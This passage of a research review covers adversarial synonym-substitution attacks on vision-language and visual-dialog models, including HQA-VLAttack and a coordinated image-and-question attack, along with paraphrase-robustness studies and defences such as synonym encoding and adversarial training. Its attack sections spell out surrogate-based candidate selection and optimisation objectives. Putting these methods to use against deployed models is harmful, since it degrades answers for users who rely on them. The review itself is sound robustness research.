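Yu and Rieser recommend using visually grounded word vectors, which represent words partly by the scenes they describe, to find better replacements. Their preprint gives Visual Word2Vec as an example. Kottur, Vedantam and colleagues developed it in *Visual Word2Vec (vis-w2v)* (2015) because text alone misses some connections between words. Their main example is "eats" and "stares at", which seem unrelated in text even though people who are eating usually look at their food.

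The method starts with ordinary word vectors from word2vec, a program that learns them from large amounts of text, and adjusts them with pictures made from clip art. Clip art has the advantage that the positions, poses and gazes of all the figures are known exactly. The training works like this:

1. Describe each scene by features such as which objects are present, where they are, and where people are looking.
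2. Sort the scenes into $N_K$ groups with similar features.
3. Take the words that describe a scene and average their vectors.
4. Predict the scene's group from this average, and adjust the vectors to improve the prediction.

If $S_w$ is the set of words, $\mathbf{u}_w$ the vector of word $w$, and $G(v)$ the group of scene $v$, the average and the cost to minimize are

$$H = \frac{1}{|S_w|}\sum_{w \in S_w} \mathbf{u}_w, \qquad -\log P\big(G(v) \mid S_w\big)$$

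where the model computes the probability from $H$. Words that describe similar scenes must lead to the same predictions, so their vectors move closer together. Words that never occur with a scene keep their original vectors.

Kottur and colleagues report improvements over word2vec on three tasks. The first was judging whether a statement such as "boy eats cake" is plausible, with 14,332 test statements drawn from captions of real photographs. The other two were deciding whether two descriptions belong to the same scene and finding a scene from a short description.

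An attacker could use these vectors in place of TextFooler's counter-fitted ones and take the nearest neighbors as candidates. This might well rule out "furnace" as a substitute for "fireplace", because furnaces and fireplaces appear in different kinds of rooms. But it would require training scenes that contain both, and the clip-art collection for the plausibility task has only 4,260 scenes.

This plan has two problems. The first is that words for similar scenes are often not synonyms. "Is the man eating the cake?" and "Is the man staring at the cake?" may have different answers, yet the method is designed to bring these verbs together. Counter-fitting pushes opposites apart, but nothing in this method's training loss does, even though an open and a closed umbrella can appear in otherwise identical scenes.

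The second problem is that each word still has only one vector. The similarity between "planes" and "aircraft" would be the same for the photo with a helicopter and the photo without one. Grounded vectors capture how words relate to pictures on average, but the effect Yu and Rieser observed concerns one particular picture. To deal with that, the attack would have to check each replacement against the image.

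No published attack seems to have tried such vectors, although some are available for download. Kottur, Vedantam and colleagues, in *Learning visually grounded word embeddings from abstract image*, provide trained vectors based on Wikipedia and on captions of COCO photographs. VisDial's training images also come from COCO, so the vocabulary should be suitable. *ViCo* (Gupta, Schwing and Hoiem, 2019) presents a later alternative, which learns from words that apply to the same image or image region. It has a similar weakness, because "white" and "plane" can apply to the same region without being interchangeable.

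### Attacks that choose words with the image

More recent attacks do use the image to choose words, but their purpose is to find the wording that will most harm the model's performance.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HQA-VLAttack*, attack models that match images with captions. The attacker never queries the victim. Instead, it works out the attack on a surrogate, a different model to which it has full access, and hopes that the victim has the same weakness. The text part has three steps:

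1. For each word in the caption, collect every word whose counter-fitted vector has a cosine above 0.4 with it. If the word has no such vector, take ten candidates from BERT instead.
2. Make a new caption for each candidate, changing one word at a time.
3. Keep the caption that matches the image least well according to the surrogate.

If $\mathcal{C}(t)$ is the set of new captions, $E_T$ the surrogate's text encoder and $E_I$ its image encoder, the chosen caption for image $v$ is

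$$t' = \underset{t^* \in \mathcal{C}(t)}{\arg\min}\; \cos\big(E_T(t^*),\, E_I(v)\big)$$

The candidate words still come from text-only vectors. Liu and colleagues prefer these to a masked language model, which could offer "hate" as a replacement for "love". They write that counter-fitted vectors guarantee semantic consistency, but this claim is too strong because their minimum similarity of 0.4 is much looser than TextFooler's 0.7 or the 0.9 that Morris and colleagues needed to satisfy human judges. They formally limit the text change to one word but set no threshold for the similarity of the whole sentence.

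The second half of the attack changes each pixel of the image by at most 2/255 of the brightness range. This table gives success rates on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, with ALBEF as the surrogate model and TCL and a version of CLIP as the victims. The attack succeeds when the victim no longer ranks the right caption or image first.

| Attack | Alters | TCL, caption search | TCL, image search | CLIP, caption search | CLIP, image search |
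|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | image | 3.1% | 6.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% |
| BERT-Attack | text | 12.6% | 28.1% | 29.3% | 43.2% |
| DRA | both | 49.7% | 58.8% | 39.1% | 48.4% |
| HQA-VLAttack | both | 73.0% | 77.6% | 52.2% | 62.1% |

HQA-VLAttack clearly beats DRA, an earlier attack that also changes both inputs. The results don't show how much the choice of word contributes. Liu and colleagues removed four components one at a time, including the counter-fitted vectors, and each removal weakened the attack. They did not test replacing the least-matching caption with a randomly chosen one, which would be needed to measure the effect of using the image. They also ran no human evaluation, so it is unknown how many of the new captions still describe their pictures.

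Other attacks use the image less or not at all in the text step. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it to choose which word to replace, by masking each word and measuring how far the result departs from the original image-text pair. The replacement is a trigger word meant to work across many inputs, not a synonym. *VQAttack* (2024), which targets visual question answering, replaces the informative words of a question with their most similar synonyms. It keeps a change only if the similarity between the new and original sentences, measured without the image, stays above a threshold.

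### Changing the question and the image together

In *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) designed an attack for questions about images, which makes it closer to visual dialog. Their surrogate model turns an image $x$ and question $q$ into one joint vector, $E_{iq}(x,q)$. A second encoder turns the answer $a$ into a vector $E_a(a)$. Training moves the joint vector toward the correct answer's vector and away from those of other answers.

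The attack then does the opposite. It adds a small change $\delta$ to the image and searches for a new question $\tilde q$ that together push the joint vector away from the answer. The search for the question minimizes

$$J = \cos\big(E_{iq}(x+\delta, \tilde q),\, E_a(a)\big) + \lambda_{lm}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde q) + \lambda_{sim}\,\rho(q, \tilde q)$$

NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the question under a language model, which is high for text that isn't fluent. The last term, $\rho$, rises as the new question becomes less similar to the old one. It is based on BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts in context. The two $\lambda$ weights set how much these penalties count.

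The attack keeps a probability for every vocabulary word at every position in the question, rather than testing candidates one by one. It adjusts these probabilities step by step using Gumbel-Softmax, a technique that allows gradient-based optimization over random word choices. The attack can change more than one word per question, so its results can't be treated as results for synonym substitution.

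Ramesh Babu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 questions that all the victim models had answered correctly. The success rates on VQA were:

| Victim model | BERT-Attack (text only) | VLAttack (both) | Coordinated attack (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 17.2% | 78.1% | 94.3% |
| BLIP | 21.0% | 48.8% | 91.0% |
| GIT | – | 78.8% | 80.4% |

On a second dataset, which tests reasoning about images, the coordinated attack succeeded between 54.5% and 73.3% of the time. The higher rates on VQA show how much damage joint changes can do, but the image could change by up to 8/255 per pixel, four times the limit in HQA-VLAttack. There is no result for the new questions with the original image. No person checked the questions either, so the success rates may include questions whose correct answer had changed.

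### Does a poor match with the image mean a changed meaning?

Attacks that lower the match between text and image risk selecting replacements that people would reject. Suppose a caption reads "A cat sleeps by the fireplace", and the candidates for the last word are "hearth" and "furnace". A good surrogate will give the "furnace" caption a lower score because the picture shows no furnace, so the attack will choose that word. The crowd workers lowered their rating for the same reason once they saw the living room.

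To make this more precise, split the surrogate's score for a text $t$ and image $v$ into two parts:

$$s(t, v) = m(t, v) + e(t, v)$$

Here $m$ is how well the text fits the picture, as judged by a person, and $e$ is the surrogate's error. A fair attack keeps $m$ high and finds a text for which $e$ is strongly negative, but minimizing $s$ can also select a text with low $m$. In an invented example, "hearth" has a fit of 0.30 and an error of −0.04, so its score is 0.26. "Furnace" has a fit of 0.18 and no error, so its score is 0.18. The attack selects "furnace", although only "hearth" exposes a mistake. As the surrogate improves, its errors shrink and the attack's choice depends more on real changes in meaning.

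In the coordinated attack, moving the joint vector away from the original can conflict with preserving the answer. Changing the question to one with a different answer, such as "Is the lamp on?" to "Is the lamp off?", is an effective way to move the vector. The similarity term should discourage such changes, but it is a penalty rather than a fixed limit, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

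Every search for a changed answer has this bias to some degree. Yu and Rieser's attack looks for words that lower the probability of the reference answer, and replacing "indoors" with "outdoors" lowers it because the meaning has changed. But Yu and Rieser at least guard against this by rejecting sentences whose similarity to the original falls below a fixed threshold, and by asking people to judge the answers with the image in view.

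The conflict is also weaker for some questions than for captions. A caption claims that something is in the picture, but "Are there any pets in the photo?" is a sensible question even when it matches the image poorly, as with a photo of an empty street. Questions such as "Is the furnace lit?" are more like captions because they assume that the object is there.

A small human study could measure how serious the problem is. Participants would see each picture with two altered captions, one using the least-matching replacement and the other a random replacement from the same candidate list, and judge whether each caption still describes the picture. If people reject the least-matching versions more often, part of the attack's success comes from changing the caption's meaning. The success rate among the captions that people accept would then be the fairer measure of the victim model's weakness.

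An attacker could also use the image as a filter, discarding replacements that no longer fit the picture before searching the rest for one that fools the victim model. People could do the filtering for a small test set. For a larger one, a separate vision-language model might do it, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the victim. If both models misread "hearth", for example, the filter would discard the replacement that exposes the error.

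## How current vision-language models respond to reworded questions

The ten models in Yu and Rieser's experiment learned their task mainly from VisDial and chose each answer from 100 candidates. Current vision-language models contain a large language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, and they write their own answers. For example, LLaVA-OneVision contains the language model Qwen2, and InternVL2 contains InternLM2. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) examined both models in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*.

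Older models typically replaced unfamiliar words with a marker, but the large language models in current systems split them into subwords, which are frequent pieces of words. "Retailers" might become "retail" and "ers", so the model still receives the whole word. Its training data also contains both "color" and "colour" in many similar sentences.

The failure on "What colour is the plane?" should therefore be rare in current models, although nobody seems to have repeated the test. If it no longer occurs, swaps between British and American forms, which made up about a third of the successful attacks on MCA-I-H, would no longer work either. The effect of ordinary synonyms is harder to predict, because a model that recognizes the word "furnace" must still infer whether the user means the fireplace.

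### Deciding whether two written answers differ

R@k, MRR and NDCG all require a list of candidate answers. Researchers can have a vision-language model rank such a list, as they did with BLIP-2, but if the model writes its own answer, they need another way to decide whether rewording the question has changed it.

The simplest way to check whether two answers agree is exact match, which compares them as strings of text. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026), which presents a method for training models to answer consistently, uses it. Exact match works for one-word answers, but it counts a switch from "White" to "The plane is white" as a change.

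*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) uses a program to classify answers to yes/no questions by keyword. The program treats "present" and "visible" as yes, and "absent" and "not seen" as no. The study excludes the answers that the program can't classify, such as "cannot determine", which make up between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses. If a model switches from "No" to "cannot determine" when a question is reworded, the change is therefore not counted, although the user has lost an answer.

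A third option is to use another language model to judge the answers. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-14B to score answers to questions about images. A judge model can accept "cream" when the reference answer is "off-white", but each of its mistakes may look like a failure of the model being tested. People should check a sample of its judgments, including some where only the style of the answer changed.

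With more than two wordings, one can measure how widely the answers spread. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, use the entropy of the answers:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of wordings that produce answer $a$. If a model answers "yes" to all eleven versions of a question, the entropy is zero and Rosenfeld and colleagues call the sample stable. With ten "yes" and one "no", it is 0.30 (using natural logarithms), and with six "yes" and five "no", it is 0.69. Entropy does not depend on which answer is right, so a model that answers ten of the eleven versions correctly gets the same value as one that answers ten incorrectly. Calculating entropy also requires grouping equivalent answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using questions with a few fixed options or instructions to answer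 in a word or short phrase.

None of these measures matches Yu and Rieser's definition of attack success, which requires a correct answer to become wrong. A flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes, also includes changes from one wrong answer to another and from wrong to right. A model that samples its words at random can also give different answers to the same question, even when the wording stays the same. Rosenfeld and colleagues and Sadanandan and Behzadan turned sampling off where they could, so that they could attribute a changed answer to the new wording.

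### Ten rewordings of each question

Rosenfeld and colleagues studied how models respond to harmless changes not chosen to cause errors. They prompted the language model Qwen3-8B to reword each question ten ways without changing its meaning. They also translated the questions into eleven languages and made small changes to the images, such as shifting them by a few pixels.

The main dataset for rewording was NaturalBench, which has 7,600 samples, each with an image and a question. It pairs every question with two images that have different answers, so a model that ignores the image can't get both right. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

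The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench are below. Its accuracy on all samples was 78.7%.

| Changes that leave the answer the same | Share of samples | Accuracy on these samples |
|---|---|---|
| All rewordings | 67% | 85% |
| All translations | 61% | 87% |
| All image changes | 71% | 88% |
| All rewordings and image changes | 55% | 89% |
| All three kinds | 43% | 91% |

A third of the samples received at least two different answers across eleven wordings. The paper's table shows that the other 67% received the same answer every time, which is consistent with the "more than 60%" given in its text.

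Stable samples are more often correct, but the difference has limits. For the overall accuracy to be 78.7%, the model must have been right on about 66% of the samples that rewording could change:

$$\frac{0.787 - 0.67 \times 0.85}{0.33} \approx 0.66$$

For about 10% of all samples, the model gave the same incorrect answer to every wording, so rephrasing those questions would not help a user.

A high confidence score doesn't guarantee a stable answer. The correlation between the model's confidence and its stability was 0.76 for image changes but only 0.28 for rewordings. A developer would therefore have to try other wordings to find the questions where wording matters.

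Rosenfeld and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to preserve the meaning of the questions it reworded, but they describe no human check of the results. Some answers may have changed reasonably because the rewording changed the question's meaning. Chiang and Lee's findings about synonym attacks are a reason for caution, though a language model that rewrites a whole sentence should preserve meaning better than substitution from a list of neighboring word vectors.

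Rosenfeld and colleagues report results on reworded questions for only one model. They tested four other open models and two closed ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but their tables for these six cover only changes to the image. The abstract lists both closed models among the systems that often fail under "harmless rephrasings", but gives no figure for either.

### Predicting which answers are right

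Rosenfeld and colleagues used the link between stability and correctness to predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. They recorded which samples stayed stable in smaller open models under each kind of change, then trained a linear classifier on three quarters of the samples to predict Gemini's correctness on the rest.

The classifier found 40% of Gemini's correct answers with a precision of 92%, meaning 92% of the answers it selected were correct. Gemini's own confidence score found only 21% at the same precision. When Rosenfeld and colleagues used the confidence score to select as many correct answers as the classifier had, the score's precision was 87%.

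Gemini answered 82% of the samples correctly, so accepting every answer would give a precision of 82%. The classifier improves on this by ten points but leaves out most of the correct answers. The result is still useful because the classifier needs no access to the larger model's internals. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from rewording, since the classifier could also use stability under image changes, which was more closely linked to accuracy.

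### Eight ways to ask about a color

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested rewording as a secondary check in a study of how models respond when a picture contradicts general knowledge. One of their images shows a blue banana. A model that calls it yellow is relying on general knowledge about bananas instead of the picture.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested eight wordings of a question about an object's color on 100 samples with each of three models (LLaVA-v1.5, LLaVA-Next and InternVL2). The baseline wording was "What color is the banana?", with the name of the object changing from image to image. The seven alternatives included "Can you tell me the color of the banana?" and "Identify the color of the banana."

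On average, the alternative wordings agreed with the baseline 93.9% of the time, and 81.7% of samples had the same outcome for all eight. If the changes had occurred independently, only about 64% of samples would have been fully stable:

$$0.939^7 \approx 0.64$$

The changed outcomes were concentrated in a minority of samples. With seven alternative wordings, each with a 6.1% chance of changing the outcome, the average was 0.43 changes per sample. All of these changes fell on the 18.3% of samples that were unstable, so the outcome for an unstable sample changed under about 2.3 of the seven wordings on average.

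Of two larger models, Qwen2-VL-72B matched its baseline 93% of the time and InternVL2-26B only 80%, so larger models are not necessarily more stable.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues based these figures on which of two possible next words, such as "blue" and "yellow", the model scored higher, not on its written answers, so a switch to "green" or "not sure" would not show up. The method may also penalize some wordings unfairly. InternVL2-26B favored the color in the picture least often after "Can you tell me..." and "Describe...", which both invite a reply that starts with a word other than a color. Its scores for color words at the start of the reply may therefore be a poor guide to what it would eventually write.

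All eight versions contain the word "color", so the test includes no synonym substitutions. It shows how three models respond when the wording around that key word changes, whereas Yu and Rieser's attack replaces the key word and keeps the rest of the sentence.

The study's closest equivalent to a word swap was changing "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?" Agreement on these questions was only 48% to 54%. The two words are opposites, so the correct choice between two objects should change, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models were partly matching keywords instead of comparing sizes.

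### Synonyms compared with other rewordings

Sadanandan and Behzadan provide the best evidence on synonyms in recent models, though only for chest X-rays. They built a benchmark of 26,850 questions and 92,856 rewordings, and sorted the rewordings by type:

| Type of rewording | Example | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "pneumothorax" to "collapsed lung" | 6–8% |
| Sentence structure | active to passive voice | 10–15% |
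| Framing of presence or absence | "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" | 25–35% |

Sadanandan and Behzadan found that synonyms changed fewer answers than any other type of rewording, and that the types ranked in the same order for every model they tested. The synonyms were good by the standards of the VisDial attacks, since "cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart" mean the same thing to a doctor. The result suggests that a test limited to synonyms would miss most of these models' sensitivity to wording.

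The high figure for framing is harder to interpret because "any sign of" requires less evidence than "is there". A careful radiologist might answer yes to the first and no to the second. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, had classified each rewording as equivalent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 matched its verdicts in 458 of 500 cases, but both models could have missed the same slight difference in meaning.

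Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested those two general-purpose models as targets. On one of the three X-ray collections, the flip rate was 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions, because they come from the 500 hardest, which the researchers selected because many models had changed their answers to them.

The exact rates are less trustworthy than the order of the three types. The paper defines a flip as a change under at least one rewording of a question, but its main table labels the rates "per-paraphrase". For MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, the table gives 6.7% on one X-ray collection, while *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives 0.16% per pair of questions on the same benchmark. Different counting methods could explain part of this gap,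 but hardly a factor of 40, because each question has only 3.5 rewordings on average.

Some rewordings were not chosen to cause errors, so they changed answers that an attack would have left alone. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about tissue samples. Rewording changed 8% to 23% of their answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), one model, InternVL, changed 37.6% of its answers about breast density, and its accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

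Both results are possible because most of the changes in the mammography test were from one wrong answer to another, and gains can cancel losses among the rest. Accuracy alone would make these models look robust. A synonym attack prevents this canceling because it searches only for wordings that hurt the model.

A model that ignores the image can give more stable answers to reworded questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced X-rays with blank gray images and found that MedGemma-27B gave the same answer as before 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. The larger model also had a lower flip rate on the same questions, 9.4% compared with 18.2%, so some of its stability may come from relying less on the image. However, a third model, CheXagent, repeated its answer on 71.2% of the blank images and still had the highest flip rate, 28.1%.

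A "rephrased" question does not always ask the same thing as the original. In *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of cultural knowledge, the original questions give a region and ask for a food or custom, while the rephrased ones give the food or custom and ask for the region. Singla and colleagues' question variants are new, harder questions about the same images, so Qwen3.5-9B's drop from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on the hardest variant is not evidence of sensitivity to wording. *PARC* (2025), which compared 22 vision-language models, distinguished simple rephrasings from changes that alter the expected answer and found that the models handled the simple rephrasings better.

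### BERT-Attack on models that explain their answers

*Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used BERT-Attack on models that answer a question about an image and then explain the answer. The attacked models use DistilGPT2, a small language model trained on image captions. Like current models, DistilGPT2 uses subwords and writes free text, but it is far smaller. The paper leaves larger models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL to future work.

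They used the Universal Sentence Encoder with a similarity threshold of 0.8, which is stricter than Yu and Rieser's 0.5. Three of their examples show what an explanation adds:

| Original word | Replacement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Why is the woman *wearing* goggles?" | using | The answer changed from protecting her eyes to taking photographs. |
| "Is this room *clean*?" | neat | The answer stayed "yes", but the reason became "There is a toilet and a sink." |
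| "Is this at an *event*?" | invitational | The answer became "no", because there were supposedly no people in the picture. |

In the second example, a test that checked only the answer would find nothing wrong. The explanation suggests that the model no longer connects the question to how tidy the room is, although a poor explanation does not prove that the answer came from poor reasoning.

The third replacement is a bad synonym, despite the stricter threshold. An invitational is a competition for invited participants, and the picture shows people in costume, so "no" may well be right. The explanation is still clearly false, because the picture is full of people. Explanations can therefore reveal an error even when a poor synonym makes the answer hard to judge.

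Yeh and colleagues report answer accuracy and several scores for how closely the explanations match human-written ones, but not an attack success rate. They compare BERT-Attack with a simpler attack that makes one noun plural. BERT-Attack lowered BLEU-2, which counts shared words and word pairs, by 4% on one dataset. On another, it lowered METEOR, a score that also accepts synonyms, by 1.9%. Explanations that came with a correct answer also got worse.

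The differences are modest, and the scores measure them indirectly. A model that explains why a room is "neat" may use different words from a person who explained why it was "clean", which would lower its BLEU-2 score even if the explanation was fine. Counting how often an explanation contradicts the picture or the model's earlier explanation would more directly test what Yeh and colleagues wanted to show, but people or a judge model would have to read each explanation.

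### Average wording and worst wording

The tests of rewording and the synonym attacks produce percentages that look comparable:

| Test | What changes | How the wording is chosen | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Rieser, MCA-I-H | about one word | search using the model's output | 9.6% |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | the whole question, ten times | a language model writes it | 33% |
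| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, three models | the words around "color", seven times | the researchers write it | 18.3% |

Rosenfeld and colleagues allowed much larger changes to the sentence and took their questions from a dataset designed to be hard for vision-language models, so their results don't show that Qwen2.5-VL-7B is less robust than a model from 2020.

Average-case and worst-case results can differ greatly, even with the same questions and the same allowed rewordings. If a share $p$ of the allowed rewordings changes the answer to a question, a single random rewording changes it with probability $p$, and at least one of $k$ independent random rewordings does so with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. A search that tries every allowed rewording will find one that changes the answer whenever $p$ is above zero.

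Suppose two hypothetical models both change 4% of their answers under a single random rewording. In the first, 20 of every 100 questions are sensitive, each with a probability $p = 0.2$ that the answer changes, and the answers to the other 80 never change. In the second, $p = 0.04$ for every question.

| | One random rewording | Ten random rewordings | Complete search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes concentrated on 20% of questions | 4% | 18% | 20% |
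| Changes spread evenly | 4% | 34% | 100% |

Average stability therefore sets no useful limit on what an attacker can achieve, because that also depends on how the changes are distributed. The clustering that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found is reassuring in this respect, but they tried only seven alternatives, and a model whose answer stays the same across all seven may still change it on the fiftieth.

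Rosenfeld and colleagues' image tests show the same gap in a real model. A single small change to the image altered 7% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, but for 36% of the samples, at least one of the 27 changes altered the answer. For text-only models, *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) found that the best of several equivalent prompts can give Llama-2-13b-chat twice the quality score of the worst.

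Average results better reflect ordinary use, while a worst-case search better shows what a determined attacker could do or whether any common word makes the model fail. There is little worst-case evidence on current vision-language models. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) comes closest. It applied character, word and sentence attacks to 1,000 exam-style questions with images, and each kind changed more than 30% of GPT-4o's responses. However, the questions have over 20 words each and the attacks could alter varying amounts of text, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of replacing one word in six. GPT-4o is also several generations old.

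### No test within a dialog

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run a synonym attack on the questions in a multi-turn dialog about an image. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) has a similar setting, but it alters the image to influence a later answer, such as which phone the model recommends. Its rewordings are alternative user prompts rather than the attack itself. Other recent work on dialogs adds distracting or false statements to the history. Attacks that use the image to choose a word, such as that of Liu and colleagues, target models that match images with captions.

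It is therefore unknown whether dialog history still protects a model when someone changes a word in the question. A language model that can already interpret "residence" needs a caption mentioning a house less, so history may help it less than it helped the MCA models. History could still help with questions such as "Are any of them retailers?", where the model needs the earlier rounds to resolve "them".

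Current vision-language models would make it easier to test whether the earlier conversation affects how a model responds to reworded questions. Yu and Rieser had to compare MCA-I with MCA-I-H, two networks trained separately. A current model accepts a question with or without the earlier conversation, so researchers could test the same network both ways, and differences in training could not affect the result.

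## Defences against word substitution

A developer can intervene on the text before the model receives it, on the training, or on the model's answers. Nobody appears to have tested any of the methods in this section against synonym attacks on visual dialog questions. The methods with the most evidence come from text classification, where the texts are usually much longer than these questions.

### Giving synonyms the same code

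Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, turn synonyms into the same word before the model sees them. They place a lookup table in front of the model and train the model on the text that comes out of it. A program builds the table from counter-fitted word vectors, the kind that TextFooler uses. It goes through the dictionary from the most common word to the rarest:

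1. If the word already has a code, skip it.
2. Otherwise, find its nearest neighbors, at most ten, within a distance of 0.5.
3. If any of these neighbors has a code, give the word the code of the closest one. If none has, the word becomes its own code.
4. Give the same code to every neighbor that doesn't have one yet.

Suppose an attack turns "What color is the house?" into "What colour is the residence?" The neighbors in this table are invented:

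| Word, from common to rare | Neighbors within 0.5 | Code | Where the code comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| house | home | house | the word itself |
| home | house, residence | house | "house" passed it on |
| color | colour | color | the word itself |
| colour | color | color | "color" passed it on |
| residence | home | house | its neighbor "home" |

Both versions reach the model as "What color is the house?", so the attack has no effect. "Residence" gets the code "house" through "home", although "residence" and "house" are more than 0.5 apart. Such chains extend the protection, but they can also give the same code to less similar words.

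A developer would have to encode the caption and the earlier rounds of dialog as well as the question, so that "home" in the caption still matches "house" in the question. Encoding the candidate answers would be more of a problem, because "gray" and "grey" would become the same answer.

This table shows the accuracy of two text classifiers before and after the synonym attack PWWS:

| Model and dataset | Normal training | Adversarial training | Synonym encoding |
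|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, film reviews | 87.3 → 2.2 | 89.6 → 3.6 | 86.8 → 77.3 |
| LSTM, news topics | 92.6 → 30.0 | 92.8 → 56.0 | 90.9 → 86.5 |
| LSTM, question topics | 71.6 → 21.1 | 71.7 → 22.9 | 69.0 → 54.9 |
| BERT, film reviews | 92.3 → 40.7 | 92.5 → 52.2 | 89.5 → 89.3 |
| BERT, news topics | 94.6 → 68.0 | 94.7 → 78.0 | 94.1 → 88.5 |
| BERT, question topics | 77.7 → 34.3 | 76.5 → 47.5 | 76.2 → 66.8 |

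Synonym encoding lowers accuracy on unaltered text by at most three points and prevents most of the damage from word substitution. However, Wang and colleagues built the synonym sets for all methods from the same word vectors, apparently including the sets for the attacks. If so, few of the substitutes available to the attacks were words that the encoding had not already merged with the originals.

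BERT-Attack gets its candidates from a language model, so it would more often propose a word from a different cluster. TextFooler might also do this, because it accepts words with a cosine as low as 0.7, while a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875 if the vectors have length one.

### When the merged words differ

If the table gives "fireplace" and "furnace" the same code, Yu and Rieser's attack with this pair fails. But if a picture shows a cold fireplace and a burning furnace, the correct answer to "Is the fireplace lit?" is "no" and the correct answer to "Is the furnace lit?" is "yes". The model receives the same text for both questions, so it must get one of them wrong. More training can't help, because the table removes the difference before the model gets the question.

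A smaller distance limit would keep the two words apart, but then the attack would work again. No single limit suits every picture.

Wang and colleagues considered the objection that merged words are not always synonyms. They replaced 10% of the words in news texts with arbitrary words from the dictionary and found that a normally trained classifier's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. This result probably doesn't carry over to visual dialog, where questions are much shorter.

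The table would also merge many singulars with their plurals, since Chiang and Lee found that forms of the same word tend to lie closer together than real synonyms. That would block another group of attacks, but the model could no longer distinguish a question about one dog from one about several.

A much smaller table of only British and American variants would avoid nearly all of these problems. It would undo the substitution in about a third of the successful attacks on MCA-I-H, although the attacker might find a different harmful word for some of those questions.

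### Replacing words at random

Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, object that a fixed table shows the model too few variations. Their method changes the training texts at random each time the model sees them:

1. Pick a substitution rate between a minimum and a maximum.
2. Choose that share of the words at random.
3. Replace each chosen word with a random synonym, and train on the result with the original label.

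The same random replacement takes place when the model is in use, so an attacker's word may be replaced before it reaches the model. If the word stays, the model was probably trained on similar wordings.

Random substitution raised an LSTM's accuracy on film reviews under the PWWS attack from 26.3% to 82.2%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 88.8% to 87.0%. When classifying questions by topic, it raised accuracy under attack from 29.1% to 64.3%.

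Wang and Wang also report that their method beats synonym encoding on the film reviews, with 82.2% against 77.3%. They copied the 77.3% from the synonym encoding paper because its code wasn't public. The unprotected LSTM kept 26.3% accuracy in one paper's experiment and 2.2% in the other's, so the two experiments were not equally hard and the five-point lead is weak evidence that Wang and Wang's method is better.

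Random replacement also makes the attacker's search less reliable, because the model may answer the same question differently on the next try. A patient attacker could repeat each query and average the results. Wang and Wang don't report testing this.

In visual dialog, the method can change the right answer to a question even when there is no attacker. For example, it may change a user's question from "Is the fireplace lit?" to "Is the furnace lit?"

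### Training on successful attacks

Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data with their original labels, so that the model learns to give the same answer when words are replaced. Wang and colleagues used PWWS to generate examples equal to 10% of the training set. In their results above, this helped BERT by 10 to 13 points but barely helped the LSTM on film reviews. They suspect that there were too few examples, and generating more is slow.

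Visual dialog would have the same difficulty. Ten percent of the VisDial training questions is about 123,000. BERT-Attack succeeded on 9.6% of the validation questions for MCA-I-H, so at that rate it would have to go through practically the whole training set to find that many successful attacks. At roughly 11 queries per question, this would take over 13 million queries, and the model's weaknesses may change once it has trained on the results.

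Some of the examples would also have the wrong label. Crowd workers did not confirm the original answer for 27 of Yu and Rieser's 198 attacks. If the training data pairs "Are they outdoors?" with the answer to "Are they indoors?", the model learns to confuse the two questions.

Interval bound propagation calculates how far any permitted combination of substitutions could move the model's output, and trains the model to keep its answer correct within those limits. It therefore doesn't need to search for adversarial examples. An LSTM trained this way to classify questions by topic was only 51.2% accurate before any attack, compared with 71.6% after normal training. Wang and colleagues left out BERT because the method is too hard to apply to large pre-trained models.

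Kang and colleagues used self-training, and Park and colleagues added extra training rounds. Both methods also change how the model is trained, but both groups altered the dialog history in their tests, not the questions.

### Rewarding answers that agree

*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* presents ConVLM, a vision-language model trained using pairs of questions whose answers should agree. For example, if the answer to "Has the batter hit the ball?" is "yes", the answer to "Is the ball flying towards or away from the batter?" should be "away".

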